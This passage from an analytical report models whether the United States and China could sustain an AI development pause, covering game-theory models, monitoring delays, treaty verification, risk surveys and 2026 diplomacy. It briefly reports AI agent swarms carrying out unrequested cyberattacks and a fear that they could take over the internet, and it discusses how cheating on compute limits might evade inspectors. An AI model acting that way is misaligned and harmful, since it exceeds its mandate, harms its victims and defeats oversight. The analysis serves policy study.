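In the earlier example, a country gained 16 by accelerating against a baseline rival and lost c because of the added danger. If c is 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 when AGI arrives. Suppose each country has to choose one pace and keep to it until then. On average there are (1 − h)/h rounds before AGI arrives, so restraint is worthwhile only if it pays more than accelerating alone in each of those rounds, by at least

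6h / (1 − h)

If h is 10 percent, there are nine such rounds on average, and restraint must yield about 0.67 more in each. If h is 50 percent, there is one on average, and restraint must yield 6 more. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate these returns, and accelerating might well yield more than restraint.

Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI approaches, but only in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, the game is a stag hunt, and a country that accelerates alone loses 4 when AGI arrives. Restraint is worthwhile even if acceleration yields up to 0.44 more per round when h is 10 percent, or up to 4 more when h is 50 percent. Two countries that took the danger seriously enough would find restraint easier as AGI came closer.

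Countries that can respond to each other also need less of an incentive to keep a pause. Suppose c is 10 again, both paces give the same payoff before AGI arrives, and the countries follow a grim trigger. A cheater gets the extra 16 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it loses the 10 in any case, because the race it starts will end in a risky AGI. If the rival responds after one round, the expected gain from cheating is 16h − 10, where h is the chance that AGI arrives in that round. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off if h is below 62.5 percent.

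| Chance per round that AGI arrives, h | Extra return per round that restraint needs if countries can't respond | Rounds that cheating can stay hidden without becoming worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 9 |
| 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 75% | 18 | 0 |

When AGI is distant, the threat works even if the rival is slow to notice cheating, but when AGI is close, it works only if the rival notices almost at once.

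Grim trigger also deters a country only if the mutual acceleration it threatens is worse for that country than continued restraint. If accelerating, alone or together, gave a country a payoff 1 higher per round than restraint, grim trigger would work only when h was between about 11 and 58 percent. Below about 11 percent, the higher payoffs over many rounds would outweigh the danger at the end. Profits from faster AI development could therefore undermine an agreement long before anyone was close to AGI.

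Abraham and colleagues keep h constant but note that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries expected h to pass 62.5 percent, the threat of a race would deter them less even before that point, because they would expect a race anyway. Their model also assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive at either pace. Under a real pause, AGI would not arrive while both countries complied, so the game would end only if somebody cheated or the pause broke down.

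### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace rounds with continuous time and let the danger depend on how far AI is ahead of safety work. The players are again two firms that might stand in for the United States and China. In the cooperative outcome, both firms advance only as fast as safety does. Amodei has called for this rather than a full stop.

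The model works as follows:

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (stopped) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold marks the capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. It advances at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1.
- The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disaster strikes. It is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold it is positive, and it may grow with the distance.
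- A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αX − βY), where X is its own capability and Y is its rival's. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. If the leading firm is already above the threshold, its existing AI remains dangerous even after development stops, until safety catches up.

For a worked example, let α be 2, β be 1 and g be 0.5, and let the firms discount future profits at a rate r of 3. Suppose the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold with equal capability, their future profits, as a multiple of present profits, are worth:

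- Both keep pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.4
- Both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ)

| Hazard, λ | Value if both keep pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Racing, or keeping pace |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing, or keeping pace |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Keeping pace |

The first cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Racing makes both firms faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by 0.5. Both would rather race if the hazard is below this cutoff, as in a deadlock, and keep pace if it is above.

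The second cutoff, (1 − g)α, is 1 and concerns a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will always race. The leader can avoid danger for a while by waiting at the threshold until the rival catches up, but this reduces its profit growth by 1. If the hazard is below 1, waiting isn't worthwhile. In an example with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh find that waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. If the hazard is above 1, a leader would wait even though its rival never would, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

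Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt. If the hazard grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. They show that grim trigger can sustain keeping pace between the cutoffs. If the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, grim trigger works exactly when both firms prefer keeping pace to racing.

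Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. This is because faster safety research lets firms that keep pace advance almost as fast as firms that race, which weakens the incentive to race. It also makes racing less dangerous, which strengthens that incentive, but by a smaller amount.

Starting late makes cooperation harder. If two equal firms are already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and while they wait they lose growth and remain in danger. At a hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that they will wait only if safety catches up within about 0.12 units of time, where one unit is the time in which the profits of two firms that keep pace grow by about 65 percent. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.04 units. If safety would take longer than the limit to catch up, the firms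 race forever.

A firm with a lead earns more than its rival but never gains control over that rival. To apply the model to countries that fear domination, a modeller could raise both α and β. With α at 4 and β at 3, the first cutoff would still be 0.5, but the second would rise from 1 to 2. Both outcomes would then be equilibria over a wider range, and the hazard would have to be much higher before a country slowed down against a rival that never would.

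### When progress is hidden

In the game so far, each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. In practice, companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay, d, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until it is deployed, the capability is invisible to the rival and creates neither profits nor danger.

Suppose both firms keep pace until one sees the other get ahead, and then race forever. A cheater can race for d units of time before its rival responds. By then it has built up a lead of (1 − g)d, which it never loses. With the numbers above, cheating is worth

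1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)d) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]

The first term is the value of racing against a rival that never notices. The rest is what the cheater loses because the rival eventually notices. Continuing to cooperate is worth 0.4, so cooperation lasts only if the whole expression is at most 0.4.

| Hazard, λ | Longest delay at which cooperation survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
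| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

The less dangerous the firms think racing is, the faster monitors have to detect cheating for the pause to last. At a perceived hazard of 0.9, monitors can take about seven times as long as at 0.6. If they take too long, the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

If two countries disagreed about the danger, the less worried one would need closer watching. Suppose country A estimated the hazard at 0.9 and country B at 0.6. Monitors would have to detect cheating by B within 0.09 units of time, but could take up to 0.61 to detect cheating by A. A treaty that applied the same inspections to both would need them to be fast enough to catch B.

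A pause also needs faster detection when rivalry is fiercer. With α at 4 and β at 3, the longest tolerable detection delay at a hazard of 0.9 falls from 0.61 to 0.12, because a country with an early lead takes more from its rival.

The assumption that hidden AI is harmless until its owner deploys it is doubtful when the risk is loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory. If hidden AI were dangerous even before deployment, a cheater would face the risk sooner and have less reason to cheat.

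Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, work inside them and report on unreleased models. Governments would have to give rival or neutral inspectors similar access to their most secret projects.

### Confirming that a rival has stopped

Monitors also have to confirm that a pause has begun. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so". Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, firms that stop can never restart, and each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped.

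If news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival too slowly, the firm can't expect the rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. If the news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has. Because each waits, the technology goes further than it would if each saw immediately when the other stopped. Under some conditions, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the delay, so monitoring that is twice as fast halves the upper bound on that average.

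Faster monitoring can also make things worse at first. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. If trust is very low, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race forever. In this middle range, faster monitoring means a firm loses less by waiting for proof instead of stopping at once. Some improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and further improvement can restore it. Two countries that only partly trust each other may be safer agreeing to start a pause simultaneously than waiting for confirmation.

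### What inspectors would have to detect

A published draft treaty shows how much activity countries would have to monitor during a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Existing AI systems could stay in use.

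Inspectors would have to look for four kinds of violation:

- Forbidden training in data centres that are allowed to run existing AI
- Unmonitored groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025
- Chips that a country hid before the treaty began or diverted from factories afterwards
- Banned research into better AI methods

Governments would look for hidden chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

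The research ban addresses the problem that better software can make up for weaker hardware. In recent years, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the lower limit in just over four years could match one at the upper limit today. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

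A research ban is harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so intelligence agencies could follow their work and inspectors could interview them. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of banned research. Secret research would therefore leave some traces if anyone used the results in a monitored data centre, contrary to the claim in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* that it leaves almost none. A small project that never used one would be much harder to find.

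The treaty would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using AI, so a country that broke the treaty might need little time to build a superintelligence. If the countries instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would give monitors far longer to notice a violation, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

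Whether inspectors could do all this depends largely on equipment that data centres don't yet have. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not then verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can split training between many small sites and that militaries use AI for secret work.

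In this scheme, special hardware records, for each computation, a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The owner later submits the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. Computers there check that the data matches the code and that the computation followed the rules, and report only the result of these checks. Building the recording function into new AI chips would take years, but engineers might be able to add separate devices to data centre networks after several months of focused work.

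The scheme can't check a data centre that nobody knows about, so governments would still need satellites and spies to find undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, adds that researchers have not yet worked out how to combine verification methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones.

Harack and colleagues also expect states to negotiate how long inspectors must wait before examining a computation, since a delay can protect military secrets. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that such a delay could weaken a pause. A worried country might keep pausing even if inspectors saw its rival's work months late, but a country that saw little danger could use those months to get ahead.

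## Which game do the United States and China appear to be in?

The values of p in the worked examples are invented, and neither government publishes its own estimate. Outsiders have to infer what each government believes from what experts and leaders say or from what the two countries do.

### Estimates from researchers and the public

The largest set of estimates comes from the survey of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues used to support their figure of 15 percent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the survey in autumn 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. Participants answered one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

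| Cause of the extinction or loss of power | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

On these questions, 41 to 51 percent of participants gave at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 38 percent on a separate question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes.

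The question about control is the closest to p. Its median answer was twice as high as the first question's, though it should have been lower, because the question describes a narrower event: AI could also ruin humanity while somebody controlled it. Different people answered the two questions, but the wording probably explains part of the gap. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects, citing a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

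A government that accepted the median answer of 10 percent would be exactly at the pause threshold. It would keep a pause if it valued a safe win at 9 instead of 10, and break it if the value were 11. A government that accepted the mean of 19 percent would keep the pause in either case. The survey's figures cover both careful and reckless development, so the same researchers would presumably give a higher estimate for a race.

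Another survey question comes close to comparing a mutual pause with a mutual race. It asked what speed of AI progress would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. Nobody could gain on a rival under that assumption, yet only 35 percent chose slower progress, while 38 percent chose faster. Many researchers apparently would not want even a mild, universal slowdown, although they answered in 2023 and might answer differently now.

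Estimates also depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a version of the first question. Their mean estimate before the event was about 50 percent, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. Experts also disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. A government could find a respected adviser to support almost any value of p.

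American opinion polls measure what people want governments to do, which is not quite the same as how much danger they see. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. About 60 percent supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023. These figures might matter to an American president seeking votes, but they don't measure the beliefs of China's leaders or public.

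### The call to pace the frontier

The heads of the AI companies have become more openly worried. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

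Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis also supported it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

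Amodei's change of mind was partly about what a slowdown could achieve. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous AI. He now believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. In the base model, his change of mind raises both p and R, the value of a mutual pause. If a mutual pause were worth 2 instead of 0, the pause threshold would fall from 10 to 8 percent, so a government could become more willing to pause even if its estimate of the risk stayed the same.

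The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had appeared two months before the essay. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it partly because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Public signatures can help establish common knowledge even if they change nobody's estimate of the danger, because each signatory learns that many competitors are worried too. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 people had signed by late September.

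Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. If so, company heads would have a commercial reason to support slower development, and their support would be weaker evidence that they fear a catastrophe. That motive does not explain why so many employees signed the letter, though employees often own shares, so they might profit too.

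The essay met with hostility in China. Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

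These objections are mostly about Amodei's motives. Governments already have reason to distrust a rival's warning, especially one that comes with chip controls. The ministry's response therefore shows that an American warning delivered this way is unlikely to raise Chinese officials' estimate of the danger, without showing that their estimate is low.

### Is coordination as hard as people assume?

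Five months before Amodei's essay, Grace (2026) questioned in *An easy coordination problem?* whether the heads of the AI companies were really trapped in a race. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all describe AI as a huge and imminent risk. They are also rich, powerful and unusually good at persuading people and organizing complex projects. If the four agreed they wanted a mutual pause, she asks, would they really fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to police it?

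Grace acknowledges that one of those people is the leader of China, but asks what the obstacle is. He might refuse to talk, build AI however dangerous it was to his own country, or want nothing the Americans could offer. She thinks none of these is obviously true, and suspects the four are not trying as hard as they could.

Grace's argument is strongest if everyone involved already sees the situation as a stag hunt, because the remaining problem is then trust, which skilled negotiators can build. It is weaker if somebody who must agree sees little danger, since four persuasive executives would first have to change that person's mind or incentives. The events of September tested the argument only partly, because the four men publicly agreed on slower development rather than a pause, and Amodei's version included measures to hold China back. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop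 if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not believe that, so he may not want the mutual pause Grace has in mind.

### What the two presidents have said

The Associated Press reported that on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November, according to Reuters, he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The first remark suggests a p close to zero. The second suggests some concern about AI but also shows how much he minds losing. Even if his p had risen from 1 to 5 percent between the two remarks, he would still break a pause in the base model.

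Xi Jinping has sounded more cautious about AI than Trump. During his state visit to Washington in late September, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatened humanity. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) draws this contrast and reports that the summit produced few breakthroughs. The summit's main result on AI was an agreement to hold talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

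The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not mean the talks are about AI that surpasses humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still used "artificial intelligence". The White House expected the next exchange by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese text placed it in November.

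The differences were larger when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi had been promoting cooperation on AI before Trump arrived (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| International rules | Trump rejected global regulation of AI | Xi called for cooperation on safety |
| What the leaders agreed | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed | AI should stay "always under human control" |
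| Military use | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must always be involved in decisions | No matching written statement |

The first row comes from Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) contrasts the two versions of what the leaders agreed and notes that Trump gave no details.

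Bessent described the military agreement on American television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from either side. Even if both governments keep to it, the agreement limits how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it, so a government that put p at 2 percent could sign as readily as one that put p at 20 percent.

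Xi's statements could come from a government worried enough about AI to keep to a pause, or from one that thinks it is behind and wants the country ahead to slow down. Either would call for safety and human control, so we can't tell from his statements alone which describes China.

### What policy reveals

Actions can be better evidence than words because governments give something up to take them, but the most visible American action, new curbs on AI chips, is weak evidence about p. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs as one of the strains on relations after the summit. A new rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, including those outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even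 as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

Suppose chip controls raise the American chance of winning a mutual race from 50 to 60 percent. With the usual stakes, this increase is worth 1.9 to a government that puts p at 5 percent and 1.6 to one that puts it at 20 percent. Both governments would want the controls if they expected China to race, so the controls are evidence that Washington cares who wins but don't show whether it thinks racing is safe.

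Chip controls may also change the game by raising the United States' chance of winning a race. A government that puts p at 5 percent prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause if its chance of winning is above about 74 percent, which makes its game a deadlock. A government that puts p at 20 percent would prefer the pause even if it were certain to win. Effective controls could therefore leave an American government with no interest in a treaty if it thinks the risk is low. A more worried government would still want a treaty and would have more to bargain with.

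Spending is similarly hard to interpret. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. The plan shows that a major Chinese company takes the prize seriously, but a company's hopes for profit are not the same as the Chinese government's W. A worried government might also allow the investment because it expected American companies to continue.

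Domestic rules would be better evidence of a government's p if they slowed its own companies while its rival's continued. The White House's September accord with AI companies is voluntary and doesn't limit how much research they do. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This suggests that the administration no longer treats every AI risk as a hoax. But audits barely reduce a country's chance of winning, so even a government with a low p could support them.

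### How people behave in an AI race

Experiments can show how people respond to a race, although the players are not governments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In pairs, they played two companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose Safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff for the round:

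| | Other plays Safe | Other plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Unsafe is the dominant strategy in a single round, and both players earn more if both choose it than if both choose Safe. Each round on its own is therefore a deadlock. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

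The danger came at the end. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. A loser faced no such risk. If both players had to choose one policy for a whole race of nine rounds, the average length, their expected payoffs would be:

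| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

The top row is a deadlock and the other two are stag hunts. But participants could change their choice every round, which made cheating much more attractive. Against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, that round carried only a 10 percent risk and raised the expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

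This may help to explain the main result. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less Unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the other player's previous move. When the two players were level and the participant had just played Safe, the odds of the participant choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just played Unsafe as if they had played Safe.

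The finding in the study's title is less well supported. After both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

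### Language models in the same race

The August 2026 study *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Players | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but individual people varied much more than any one model did. The researchers sorted the action sequences into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but almost all Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 sequences fell into two, both beginning with mutual Safe play. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the distance between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano.

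Some models may not have understood the game. In a comprehension test, a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Small changes in a prompt could also have large effects. In races with three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was leading, it chose Unsafe 6 percent of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63 percent of the time if it described a risk-taking one.

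Neither experiment shows what states would do, because recklessness in the game endangers only the reckless player. A player who loses to a reckless rival keeps its earnings, whereas in the base model a catastrophe ruins both countries. The experiments therefore can't test whether a shared danger makes players willing to stop together. The players also knew the exact risk and couldn't negotiate, inspect a rival's work or punish a rival under a treaty. Still, the human study suggests that one player's recklessness encourages another's, even when the personal risk is high. If officials react the same way, a pause could be vulnerable to a single suspected violation.

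### Which payoffs the evidence constrains

The best-supported ranking is that each country would rather race than pause alone (M > S). Trump accepts guardrails only if they don't leave the United States far behind, and China's commerce ministry resents a plan that would slow China more than America. Harmony is therefore unlikely, but the other three games remain possible.

Whether either country would break a pause that its rival was keeping depends on T and R, and there is much less evidence about this. Neither country has faced a rival that had verifiably stopped. The surveyed researchers' estimates of p fall on both sides of the threshold, which rises with W. If Trump's belief that "whoever wins AI, wins" means that W is 50 instead of 10, the American threshold is about 36 percent, well above the researchers' mean estimate. Xi's statements include nothing comparable about the value of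 winning.

It is also unclear whether both countries prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. If Trump puts p at 1 percent, as the "hoax" remark might suggest, even a 55 percent chance of winning would make the race slightly better for him. The call for guardrails might reflect a higher p, but he could also want them only to prevent ordinary misuse, which would not change the value of a pause. For D, the survey describes an outcome close to extinction, but it can't show how a leader would compare that with losing power to a rival.

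Trust is easier to judge than the payoffs. New chip restrictions on the day of a friendly summit, and a Chinese ministry's view of a safety proposal as a bid for hegemony, suggest that neither government is close to sure the other would pause. The more a government worries about AI risk, the less trust it would need to pause itself, but nothing either government has said or done shows how far its trust is above or below the level it would need.
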